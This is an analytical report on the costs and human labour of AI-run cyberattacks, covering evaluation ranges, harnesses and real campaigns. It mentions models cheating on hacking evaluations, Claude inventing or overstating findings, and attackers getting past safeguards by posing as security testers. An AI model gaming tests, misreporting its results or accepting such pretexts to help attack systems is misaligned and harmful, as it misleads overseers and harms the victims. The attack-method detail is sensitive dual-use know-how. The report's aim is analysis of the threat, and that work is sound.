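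The gap exists mainly because providers charge more for output tokens, which the model writes, than for input tokens, which it reads. Mythos Preview cost $125 per million output tokens and $25 per million input tokens. Crosley (2026) points out in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* that Breunig's figure is what 100 million tokens would cost if all of them were output.

An agent reads far more tokens than it writes. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and writes 1,000 tokens at each. Before each step, the model reads everything written so far, from nothing at the first step to 99,000 tokens at the last. In total, it writes 100,000 tokens and reads almost 5 million, so about 98% of the tokens are input. Pricing all 100 million tokens in Breunig's estimate at Mythos Preview's input rate would cut the estimate from $12,500 to $2,500.

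Even that is probably much too high. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cost $5 per million input tokens, so 100 million would cost $500 at the ordinary rate, but AISI's figure is $85. Most of the tokens must have been charged at a lower rate, probably because of caching, in which the provider stores recently processed text and charges much less when the model reads it again. Caching saves a lot of money when an agent keeps rereading the same history.

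Mythos Preview's list prices were five times those of Opus, so Crosley adjusts AISI's figure and estimates a few hundred dollars per attempt, or $425 if the mix of tokens was the same.

| Model | How the price was worked out | Cost of 100 million tokens | Average price per million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | Breunig: every token at the output price | $12,500 | $125 |
| Mythos Preview | Every token at the full input price | $2,500 | $25 |
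| Mythos Preview | Crosley: five times the Opus figure | about $425 | $4.25 |
| Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | AISI: advertised prices | about $85 | $0.85 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI: advertised prices | about $46 | $0.46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI: advertised prices | $1.19 | $0.01 |

The lower figures are better estimates of the computing bill, but none is the price of a successful attack. The four models that AISI priced never finished the range, so their cost per success is unknown. An attacker could buy 357 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for $425, the price of one attempt with Mythos Preview. The extra attempts would help only if DeepSeek V4-Pro had some chance of finishing, and on average it made less progress than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best hacking models even when it came out.

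If each Mythos Preview attempt cost $425 and three in ten succeeded, a completed attack cost about $1,400, or about $700 at the newer version's success rate of six in ten. Breunig's price and the April success rate give almost $42,000. A human expert working for 20 hours at $60 an hour would cost $1,200. On the lower price per attempt, the model was therefore already competitive with a person in the spring of 2026, while on Breunig's it cost about 35 times as much.

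The $50 run on Zero Energy makes the higher figure look even less relevant now. It was the fastest of the 12 runs, so the average run probably cost more, but there were no failed attempts to add to the cost.

Open-weight models look cheapest on tasks they can already do reliably. AISI compared pairs of models on short hacking tasks that both models solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for the open-weight GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. Criminals therefore have good reason to use the cheaper model for simple tasks, but may have to pay for a more capable one to compromise a whole network.

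AISI's figures use each developer's advertised prices, though AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies. Someone who runs such a model on rented or stolen hardware would face different costs. All the estimates also leave out the cost of getting into the network, building the harness and paying anyone to supervise the agent.

### Success at a fixed price

Most hacking tests report how often a model succeeds, with cost as a secondary concern. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) instead capped the cost of each attempt, usually at $2.10. The harness stopped any agent that exceeded the cap and counted the attempt as a failure. The agents were not told the limit.

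The test of attack skills was Cybench, a set of 39 problems from hacking competitions. In each, the agent has to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a program, decoding a message or something similar. Each agent could use a command line and write Python programs, and tried every problem three times, for a total of 117 attempts.

GPT-5.5 did best, with a success rate of 94.1%. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a small open-weight model, reached 86.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 76.2%. Kassianik and colleagues put the cost per solved problem at $1.16 for GPT-5.5, $1.45 for DeepSeek and $3.18 for Claude. They divided the total cost of all three rounds by the average number of problems solved in one round. Dividing by the number of successful attempts in all three rounds instead gives about $0.39, $0.48 and $1.06.

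The team recorded each agent's spending throughout, so they could also calculate the results under a lower limit. At 80 cents per attempt, DeepSeek V4 Flash would have succeeded 76.1% of the time at a total cost of $30.43. Raising the limit to $2.10 added about 12 successes for another $18.45, or roughly $1.50 each, compared with about 34 cents for each earlier success. Opus 4.8 gained 18.8 percentage points from the higher limit in one run, while GPT-5.5 gained only 2.6 because it had already solved most of the problems cheaply.

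Extra spending helped less with defence. Kassianik and colleagues gave the agents records from two staged cyberattacks and 31 questions about what the intruders had done. When they doubled DeepSeek V4 Flash's spending limit to $4.20, its score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Opus 4.8 scored 93.9% while using its tools far less often. Agents that had missed the important evidence tended to spend the extra money on more searches without finding it. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the records and questions have been public for years. Three models earned at least half the points without looking at any evidence, probably because they had seen the answers in training.

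Safeguards also affected the results. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in only 9.4% of the hacking attempts because it refused most of them. Refusals are cheap, so its cost per solved problem was the lowest of all, at 42 cents. A model can therefore have a low cost per success and still be almost useless to an attacker. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, the same model succeeded 87.2% of the time, though other conditions may also have changed between the two runs.

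The cost figures leave out servers and the time people spend reviewing results. The competition problems are also easier to price than a real attack, because each has a solution and the agent learns immediately whether it has found it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra's successful runs cost substantially less than GPT-5.6 Sol's at the same price per token, but most of the medium and hard problems remained unsolved.

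### What the simulated networks leave out

AISI's prices for The Last Ones come from a network that is easier to attack than many real ones. The agent starts inside the network, and the designers included a route to the end, so a sufficiently capable agent can always finish. A real network may have no such route, and a criminal cannot know in advance whether an agent will find one with another 50 million tokens.

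An agent on the range can also try one noisy method after another, because there are no defenders and no penalty for alarms, and each failure uses only tokens. Suppose defenders had a 2% chance of noticing the agent and shutting it out at each of the 32 steps. An agent that otherwise made no mistakes would finish only 52% of the time. At 5%, it would finish 19% of the time and need about five attempts per success, with the defenders better prepared after each one. For this reason, RAND recommends that tests include active defenders.

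Some of these objections do not apply to Zero Energy, which had better security and no planted route. It still had no security team watching, and an error in the set-up gave the agent a head start, according to Thesis9. Cheating by models can also inflate test scores, and in July 2026 AISI reported finding it in all of its hacking evaluations.

AISI came closer to real conditions when its engineers used several models to look for weaknesses in a test copy of the institute's own research platform, which had the same detection systems and defences as the live version. Crosley reports that one model found a five-step route of attack for less than £150 in tokens, although experienced engineers had to pick out the important findings. A basic commercial alarm system flagged none of the agents' activity as a security event, while a more advanced one flagged some of the aggressive behaviour as unusual.

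## How much human work is left, and what does unreliability add to it?

In an AI-run cyberattack, people still choose the victims, set up the system, help the agent when it gets stuck, judge whether its results are real and collect whatever the attack gains. How much work this takes depends on how often the agent fails and whether it detects its failures.

### From a list of victims to a payment

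A criminal who attacks online shops needs a list of targets. An agent can search for shops that run a certain outdated program, but the criminal has to decide what makes a shop worth attacking. The criminal then has to set up the harness, the model and the servers. Once the agent is running, someone may have to notice that it is repeating the same steps without progress, stop it and suggest something else. When it reports a break-in, someone has to check whether it really got in and found anything valuable. The criminal has to stay unnoticed throughout, then negotiate a ransom and collect it.

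Models have made the most progress in the middle of this process. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's models could write exploits, which are programs or inputs that take advantage of a software flaw. The team chose flaws that already had a fix, because many users take weeks to install one. Writing such an exploit used to require scarce expertise, and the team concludes that this bottleneck has largely gone. An attacker still has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, which takes time and money.

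Delivering an exploit can be a serious obstacle. In the spring of 2026, a researcher at the security company Hacktron got Claude Opus 4.6 to write an exploit for the old version of the Chrome browser built into the chat program Discord. To use it against someone on Discord, the researcher would still have needed a separate flaw in Discord's website.

Staying unnoticed may take little effort if nobody is watching. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to outside organisations during hacking tests, and Fortune (2026) reports that two of those organisations had not detected the activity. The break-ins were accidental, so no operator was trying to hide them. Crosley attributes them to a misconfigured test that put the models on the open internet. By contrast, in AISI's test on a copy of its own platform, the better alarm system detected the agent's repeated attempts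 to obtain other users' access rights. An attacker on a network with such a system would need to plan around the monitoring or risk losing access.

The work left to people can also be brief but still important. Futurism's *You're a Red Teamer, Claude* reports that Anthropic described a real espionage campaign in 2025 as an attack "executed without substantial human intervention". But a person can choose a target in a minute, and that choice determines who is harmed.

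### How errors add up

A small error rate at each step compounds over a long attack, as does a small risk of detection. If an agent has a success rate of p at each of n steps, its chance of finishing is p^n. An agent that gets each of the 32 steps of The Last Ones right 95% of the time would finish only 19% of the time. At 99% per step it would finish 72% of the time, and to finish 90% of the time it would need about 99.7% per step.

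This assumes that every mistake is fatal. Suppose instead that the agent notices and repairs a share r of its mistakes. The chance of finishing is then

[1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]^n

If each step still has a 95% chance of success, an agent that repairs half its mistakes finishes 44% of the time, and one that repairs 90% of them finishes 85% of the time. Repairing 80% of mistakes has the same effect as raising the success rate of each step from 95% to 99%. This helps explain why agents became so much better at long attacks once they could recover from errors.

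However, real steps vary in difficulty. GLM-5.2's stall after step 11 of the range looks more like the result of one step it could not do than of a run of bad luck. Retries would do little to fix that, but a few minutes of an expert's help might make a large difference.

A person can also repair ordinary mistakes. An agent with a 5% error rate per step makes an average of 1.6 mistakes in 32 steps. If each takes ten minutes to fix, the operator works about 16 minutes per attack, which costs $16 at $60 an hour. Restarting the agent until it finishes by itself would take about five attempts on average. If every attempt ran to the end, at $85 each, the four extra attempts would cost about $350. Human help is much cheaper, but only if the operator knows when to step in. An operator who has to watch the agent for eight hours to catch the mistakes spends eight hours on the attack instead of 16 minutes.

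### Finding out early, late or never

The same error rate can be a minor problem or a serious one, depending on when the agent detects its mistakes. The figures below again assume 32 steps, each with a 95% chance of success.

| When the agent discovers a mistake | Average steps per completed attack |
| --- | --- |
| At once, and it can redo the step | 34 |
| At once, but it has to start the attack again | 83 |
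| Only at the end of the attack | 165 |

If the agent never detects that an attack has failed, it may report five completed attacks when only one has worked, and a person has to find out which one.

Running a program gives almost instant feedback. In Xiao, Abbott and colleagues' tests on Microsoft Windows, the agent could run its code on a test machine and learn within moments whether it had caused a crash. The grading software confirmed each success by running the code again on a fresh machine and checking whether an ordinary user had gained full control. Another model then looked for cheating. Claude Mythos Preview made three attempts at each of 21 flaws and produced eight full exploits for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. People did not need to examine every failed attempt.

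Other parts of an operation give worse feedback. A victim may answer a fraudulent email after several days or not at all, and silence doesn't show what was wrong with the email. The agent can't tell that it has set off an alarm until the defenders shut it out. If the criminal asks for too large a ransom, the victim may simply stop replying. A laboratory procedure can take days to fail. An agent that is excellent at fixing its own code may therefore be much less reliable at the rest of an operation.

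### The price of checking

Checking takes effort even when running the agent costs almost nothing. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built from 1,507 real flaws in 188 software projects. Agents received a program's source code and a short description of a known flaw, and had to produce an input that triggered it. Detection tools made the program crash when an input caused certain kinds of memory error.

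Some inputs also caused crashes, 759 in all, in versions where the developers had already fixed the flaw. These crashes eventually led to nine previously unreported flaws. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an analysis by a technology company, points out that this is about 84 crashes per new flaw and argues that the real expense is the time people spend sorting them. Assuming an hour per crash at $100 an hour, each new flaw would cost about $8,400 to confirm.

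But people examined only 35 of the 759 crashes, the ones that recurred when Wang and colleagues reran the inputs on the latest version of each program. Manual analysis then removed duplicates and established the causes, leaving the nine new flaws. At an hour per crash, that analysis would cost about $390 per flaw.

The team also let agents search 431 projects for any flaw. This time the agents worked on the latest versions from the start, and far fewer of the crashes were useless.

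| Search | Crashes to check by hand | Confirmed new flaws | Cost per flaw at $100 per crash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known flaws, with no automatic filter | 759 | 9 | $8,430 |
| Known flaws, after the automatic rerun | 35 | 9 | $390 |
| Open search with GPT-5 | 56 | 22 | $250 |
| Open search with GPT-4.1 | 16 | 7 | $230 |

An hour per crash may be too little, because Wang and colleagues cite research in which experts needed about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report. At that rate, the $390 would rise to about $1,900. Turning a confirmed flaw into an exploit and then a successful attack would take further work. On the other hand, the 724 crashes that the rerun removed came from flaws absent from the latest versions, and some of those flaws might still be useful to a criminal whose victims never update their software.

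Automatic filtering works well here because a crash is easy to recognise. Deciding whether an unusual setting is dangerous can require knowledge of the whole system. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week project in which its staff compared three ways of finding weaknesses in the copy of their research platform:

- Asking a commercial coding agent to review the source code took the least human effort to start.
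- Running an autonomous agent inside the system required the engineers to build a harness for it.
- In the most labour-intensive method to start, a security researcher worked alongside the model, approved each action and followed up the best leads by hand.

The code review took the most human time. It produced the most reports of serious problems, but an experienced engineer found that many were less serious than reported or impossible to exploit. The engineers had deliberately accepted some of these weaknesses, and others were already handled by protections elsewhere in the code that the model had not checked for. Only the most experienced staff could sort these reports reliably.

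The other two methods gave more conclusive results, and both found the weakness behind the five-step attack route. All the models' work over the two weeks cost less than £1,000 in tokens. One engineer working full-time for those two weeks at £80 an hour would have cost £6,400.

A criminal doesn't have AISI's engineers to ask, but can have the agent try each supposed weakness to see which one works, without needing to understand every report. This uses computing in place of expert judgement, but risks setting off an alarm. The criminal can also stop after finding one way in, while a defender has to work through the rest of the list.

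Models have taken over some of the checking. AISI passed some reports through a second model before its engineers saw them, and in the Windows tests a model reran and reviewed the exploits. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) used agents to help turn public records of 920 flaws into tests that can check an agent's work from discovery to repair. Checking is easiest to automate when the grader has something definite to look for, such as a crash that disappears after the repair.

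Better models also produce more to check. In the original CyberGym paper, the best combination of model and harness triggered 22% of the known flaws. By August 2026 the top scores were about 84%, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. That month, a public register run by Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, listed 2,436 findings, of which only 53 were public. The rest were under embargo to give developers time to fix them, so the register isn't a count of unchecked reports. Still, someone who maintains the software has to deal with each finding.

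### One harness for many attacks

Integration work is part of the fixed cost F in the profit formula, and a good harness can repay that cost many times over. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic measured how much a harness can add. They built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines and counted an attack as successful if it captured at least one important machine or dataset.

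The best earlier system let Claude Sonnet 4 write its own commands, guided by instructions an expert helped prepare. It succeeded on 3 of the 40 networks. With the team's harness, Incalmo, the same model succeeded on 37. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in tokens.

Without the harness, models pursued irrelevant tasks, got commands wrong and lost track of what they were doing as the record of earlier work grew. Incalmo leaves the planning to the model, which picks a broad task such as exploring part of the network. Specialised programs carry out the task, and other software records what the attack has found and gained. This gives the model fewer chances to make a mistake. If each step or task had a 95% chance of success, reducing a 32-step attack to eight tasks would raise the agent's chance of finishing from 19% to 66%.

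A smaller model, Claude Haiku 3.5, also succeeded on most of the networks with Incalmo. In this experiment, the harness mattered more than model size. Anthropic presented the result in June 2025 as evidence that models without special training in hacking could attack networks of dozens of machines with the right toolkit.

The team published Incalmo's code so that defenders could test their own networks, but attackers can download it too. It gives them much of the expertise they would otherwise have to hire, although it relies on known flaws and someone would have to extend it to handle new ones. Attackers do use free software of this kind. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, August 2026) reported that researchers at the company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

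Newer models can work with a simpler harness. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues gave their model little more than a command line, a text editor and some standard analysis tools. They still had to prepare the test machines and the grading software, which can take the most work.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) gives an unusually clear example of an attack method that takes a lot of work to set up. Their team at the research group Epoch AI used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to attack the Firefox browser. The model studied security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It built a working attack on each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, for about $1,000 of computing each.

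The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000 in computing because the team first had to build a realistic test environment and run preliminary trials. That is at least $16,700 for each of the six versions. If an attacker could reuse the same preparation for 100 versions, the cost would fall to about $2,000 each, but Firefox releases one new version a week, so this would take almost two years. A criminal might skip many of the researchers' experiments but would also have to pay for labour, which the $100,000 doesn't include.

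Some of the preparation may also lose its value. The attacks on the most recent versions all depended on one additional flaw that was not public. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, which fixed it on 27 October. An attacker who had relied on the same flaw would have had to find another.

### From 20 hours to 20 minutes

Steering Claude to Hacktron's exploit in the spring of 2026 took the researcher about 20 hours over a week, and the computing cost $2,283. Claude tried 27 approaches that failed. The researcher watched for sessions that were making no progress, ended them and suggested better directions, but didn't write the exploit or explain how to write it. Claude also kept choosing flaws that it couldn't exploit, until the researcher picked one that looked more workable.

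At $100 an hour, those 20 hours would cost $2,000, almost as much as the computing. Discord had paid Hacktron $5,000 for the last flaw it reported, so a similar reward would have left about $700 after both costs. Hacktron had published research on this kind of weakness in 2022. The steering was simple to describe, but someone without that background might not have known which failures were worth another try.

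By September, one comparable job took far less human work. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a session at Anthropic in which a researcher had GLM-5.3-Flash, a version of the Chinese model, turn the public details of a Chrome security fix into a working exploit. Crosley recounts that this took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of work by the model, which would have cost $20.40 at its developer's prices.

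The person's time was still the larger expense. Twenty minutes at $100 an hour costs $33, which brings the total to about $54, compared with almost $4,300 for Hacktron's exploit. The flaws, models and tools were different, so the 80-fold drop does not measure progress over those months. Crosley also notes that a single session does not give a success rate. If only one session in five worked, each exploit would still cost only about $270.

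By contrast, Ament and colleagues spent about $100,000 on computing to attack Chrome with GLM-5.3 and did not succeed. They were trying to build a complete attack on current versions of the browser, which may well be a harder task than the one in Anthropic's session, and they think better instructions or a stronger model might work. Even so, no one can expect to break into an up-to-date copy of Chrome for the $20.40 that Anthropic's session cost.

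Experts who work on hard targets also report doing more than occasional steering. Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I*, published in July 2026, describes a team of security researchers who used AI for repetitive work but tried to supply most of the ideas, direction and verification themselves. They often struggled to keep the model on course. The hours of human work evidently depend on the target as well as the model, and a well-defended program still takes many more hours than a neglected one.

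### Could a novice do it?

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues argue that one person could now turn a month's security fixes into working exploits in an afternoon, with a few thousand dollars and no special expertise. Ament and colleagues designed their Firefox experiment to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. But in both cases specialists chose the targets, built the test environment and decided what would count as success. The results are therefore good evidence about novices who are given a finished system, but weaker evidence about those who have to assemble one.

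The researcher in the $20.40 session also wasn't representative of a novice. A beginner might spend 20 minutes approving a bad plan and a false success that an expert could have caught in the same time.

Trials with inexperienced people can test this more directly. RAND, which reported the randomised trial that AISI commissioned, thinks AI agents have made offensive hacking possible for novices. That is most plausible for the technical stages, where an agent can try something, see it fail and try again. A novice who gets into a shop's network still has to judge what the stolen data is worth and collect a ransom without getting caught. A test that ends at the break-in doesn't measure either skill.

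Ordinary office work gives some idea of how often agents still need help from people who know them well. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without any help, up from 23% in March. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring model training to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

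OpenAI needs all of its tasks done, so its staff have to deal with the ones the agents don't finish. Similarly, a spy who needs to get into one particular ministry has to supply any skill the model lacks or wait for a better model. If an agent fails against one shop, however, a criminal can try another.

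## What do AI-run cyberattacks in the real world show?

Attacks on real victims provide figures that simulated networks cannot, such as how often an agent breaks in when nobody has designed a route for it. By late 2026, investigators had recovered enough logs and servers to describe the human role in several operations, but they could estimate the cost of very few and rarely learned how much the attacker earned.

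### Espionage with a few human decisions

In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to release it. The agent helped choose which files to steal and set the ransom demands, some of which exceeded $500,000. Anthropic didn't report any payments, so outsiders can't tell whether the extortion was profitable.

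The campaign the company disclosed in November was more ambitious. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an attempt to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a security company testing its clients' defences.

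Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, from exploring networks and finding flaws to stealing passwords and sorting the stolen data. People chose the targets and built the harness, then made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign, such as whether to move from exploring a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords to go deeper, and which data to take.

The share of work that people still do limits how many operations such a group can run without hiring. If the remaining work takes people as long as it did before, a team that hands 80% of its work to AI can run five times as many operations, and a team that hands over 90% can run ten times as many. The real gain could be larger or smaller, because 10% of the tasks may not take 10% of the time.

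Some of that time went to checking Claude's findings, which it often overstated and sometimes invented. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. These errors are a particular problem for spies, because trying a false password on a guarded system can leave a trace in the victim's records.

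Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. If a handful means three to six, the group succeeded against 10 to 20% of its targets. Anthropic did not report the computing cost. Using a commercial model also exposed the group to detection, because Anthropic could see its requests. Over ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts it found and warned the victims.

A later campaign against the Mexican government gives a better measure of operator effort. Gambit Security, an Israeli company, recovered the logs of one attacker who used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 against nine agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* lists 1,088 prompts and 5,317 commands run by AI, or about five commands per prompt. Prompting would have taken about 36 hours at two minutes per prompt, or about 91 hours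 at five minutes. Both figures are modest for attacks on nine agencies, but they exclude planning and the commands that the attacker ran by hand.

The harm in this case is disputed. TechRadar reports Gambit's finding that the attacker took "hundreds of millions of citizen records". Mexican authorities denied the breach, but OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) classifies it as an actual harm, based on Gambit's report and expert analysis.

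### Google's reports of 2026

In May 2026, Google announced the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's developers don't yet know about. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes prominent criminals who planned to use it against many victims at once. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular tool for managing computer systems. Google inferred the use of AI from the code, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score.

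The exploit worked only for someone who already had a valid username and password. Even with AI's help on the exploit, the criminals would still have had to steal or buy a login for each victim. Google alerted the software's developer and thinks it may have stopped the campaign before anyone used the exploit. Fortune (2026) reports that Google disrupted the operation before it did any damage.

The same Google report describes how a North Korean group, APT45, sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them. Google thinks the group could not practically have managed such a large collection of exploits without AI. The model replaced a lot of tedious work, but people still decided what to do with the results.

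In September, Google described an attacker who used AI agents to steal thousands of login credentials in under six hours. The attacker, who was probably after money, first broke into one organisation's cloud account, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*. The attacker then combined a coding chatbot, a prompt and prepared instruction files into a system of agents that scanned for and collected credentials. The agents fixed their own technical problems and switched between internet addresses without an operator. Their traffic came from the victim's addresses, so it looked legitimate.

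ITPro reports that the six hours covered planning, building and running the campaign. They do not seem to include the first break-in or writing the instruction files, which may have taken a skilled person much longer. But someone can reuse those files, so a second campaign could need little more than another cloud account. How many credentials worked, and what the attacker did with them, is unknown.

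State-linked groups were building similar systems. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a Chinese espionage group built an AI-assisted system for breaking into networks and working inside them, with a tool for switching between several companies' models. But eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* says Google had not yet seen an attack that was autonomous from start to finish.

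Two months later, Google reported a fully automated attack. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes the system behind it, which Google calls exploit_agent. The system monitors widely used software for security fixes. When a developer publishes one, its AI agents compare the old and new code, infer the flaw, write an exploit and run it. Nobody has to approve any of these steps.

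Google's researchers found exploit_agent on a server that its operators had left exposed. The server also held data stolen from victims, who apparently included French media, entertainment and education websites. Other scripts on the server explored networks, guessed passwords, installed webshells (small programs that let an intruder control a web server remotely) and deleted rival attackers' webshells. Comments in the code were in Russian, but Google did not name a group or a state.

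Google's claim that no human took part applies only to the intrusion. Someone still had to write the system, obtain a server and enter the access keys for the AI models. The concentration on French sites also suggests that a person chose where to direct it. In the profit formula, nearly all of the human work for exploit_agent is part of the fixed cost, and each target adds almost none.

The available evidence doesn't include a success rate. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, notes that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had breached. Otto reports that such tools leave noisy traces, so they may do poorly against a victim who is watching for attacks. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days after the developers of PHP, a programming language used on many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October. Most did not work, and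 AI had probably written them.

Google also counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. AI may well have contributed to the rise, but the count alone doesn't show how attackers found the flaws. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat group, told Matthews that attackers were mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale.

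### The Cairn campaign

The best figures on cost come from a criminal who used Cairn and left the control panels open. Cairn is a free program that coordinates several AI agents on one problem. The user gives it a starting point and a goal. The agents add each discovery to a shared record and use it to decide what to try next. A person can also add hints. Cairn's developer has said that it was not designed for hacking.

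Snorre Fagerland (2026), a researcher at the security company NorForge, describes in *Inside Cairn* more than 20 panels that probably belonged to criminals and that anyone on the internet could open. Fagerland found them with ordinary search engines for internet-connected devices. Fourteen of the panels contained more than 1,100 attack projects in total and appeared to belong to one Chinese-speaking group or individual.

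Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, describes a hacker who started using AI agents on 25 September to attack shopping sites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. By mid-October the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and had breached those of more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and the engine maker Cummins. The instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long, about the length of a short paragraph in English.

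Successful intrusions typically took around 23 hours. In one, the agents found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched digital records for other systems connected to the company. They found a control panel and discovered a subtle flaw in how it processed data. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they could make the server run their commands. Fagerland, who has worked in security for almost three decades, said that this was beyond an amateur who runs other people's scripts.

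At 23 hours each, 100 successes took the agents about 2,300 hours of work, not counting failures. One person working 40 hours a week would need more than a year to work that many hours. The agents did it in about three weeks because many could run at once.

Fagerland estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens from Claude Code and the Chinese company DeepSeek's models. With 1,200 sites attacked and 100 breached, that is about $4 per attempt and $50 per success, with a success rate of about 8%. Using Fagerland's own count of 1,100 projects, the figures are about $4.50 per attempt and a success rate of about 9%.

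These are rough numbers from an outside observer of the campaign, but they are plausible given AISI's prices. At those prices, $4 buys about 5 million tokens of Opus or 350 million of DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an agent that works for many hours on $4 would have to rely mostly on DeepSeek. However, the operator may have paid less than the list price, or nothing if the accounts were stolen.

The estimate also covers only tokens. It leaves out the servers, the time spent setting up 14 panels, any earlier trials that failed and, most importantly, the operator's labour. The table below uses an assumed value of $60 an hour for the operator's time, as in the shop example.

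| Human work per site | Total hours for 1,200 sites | Cost of labour | Total cost per breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | $0 | $50 |
| 1 minute | 20 | $1,200 | $62 |
| 5 minutes | 100 | $6,000 | $110 |
| 10 minutes | 200 | $12,000 | $170 |

The operator probably did not spend ten minutes on each site. A typical task on Fagerland's panels looked like the output of an automated process. It listed the targets as real shops in four countries with traffic between 200,000 and 1.5 million, all already confirmed by a program to accept orders.

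This screening avoids some of Herley's false positives, since the agents used their tokens only on working shops with many visitors. It also means the 8% success rate applies to a selected group of sites. Nobody outside the operation knows how many sites the operator rejected or how much the screening cost.

The harm is much less certain than the number of breaches. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took. Deere said it had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and SharkNinja said the hack had affected a separate site that held only product support information. Cummins was investigating a possible attack on a site run by a supplier. Two smaller companies confirmed that the hacker had compromised them, and the other victims did not reply.

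Fagerland thinks the aim was to gain lasting access to shops and payment systems "for later monetization". If so, the hacker had spent about $5,000 on access that might not yet have earned anything. In *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026), Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, says that agents working for a "fraction of the cost of human attackers" fundamentally change the economics. That is a fair claim about the cost of getting in, but it leaves out how much the access is worth.

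Other people were using Cairn too. One of the hackers Fagerland observed stole a large collection of credit card data, and another tried to use agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange. All the criminal activity on the panels seemed to be for money. Fagerland saw no obvious state operation, but a state's hackers would presumably protect their control panels with passwords, so he might not have been able to see one.

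### Attackers who keep more of the work

Many attackers use AI for much less than this. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covers three servers that the security company TrendAI examined, all from attacks on Japan in 2026. On the first, a free hacking tool divided the attack among 44 agents, which tested at least 19 organisations for weaknesses and wrote a report on each in the same format. On the second, a person led the attack and a language model helped with planning and tools. That operation lasted 24 days and took land records, Windows passwords and emails from a mapping server that still had its default login.

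The third operator, who was experienced and well organised, used AI only to write tools and scripts. They ran at least six campaigns between January and October. Someone who already has good tools and habits may gain little from handing control to an agent that is easier to detect. TrendAI concluded that AI had given attackers more workers but that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors".

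Gambit found the same mixture among criminals. eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* (2026) describes a group that used a commercial coding agent to speed up parts of its attacks. The group had to keep telling the agent that the work was legitimate security testing. This took operators little effort, but an unattended system would have to make the claim automatically or use a model that works without it.

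### A ledger of 289 reports

The security writer Daniel Miessler keeps a public ledger, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), of attacks since 2023 in which attackers used AI or probably did. On 17 November 2026 it contained 289 reports. AI assisted a human in 197 of them (68%), did attack work under some human direction in 67 ("semi-autonomous"), and ran the attack on its own in 25.

| Year | Reports | AI did attack work | Share |
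| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

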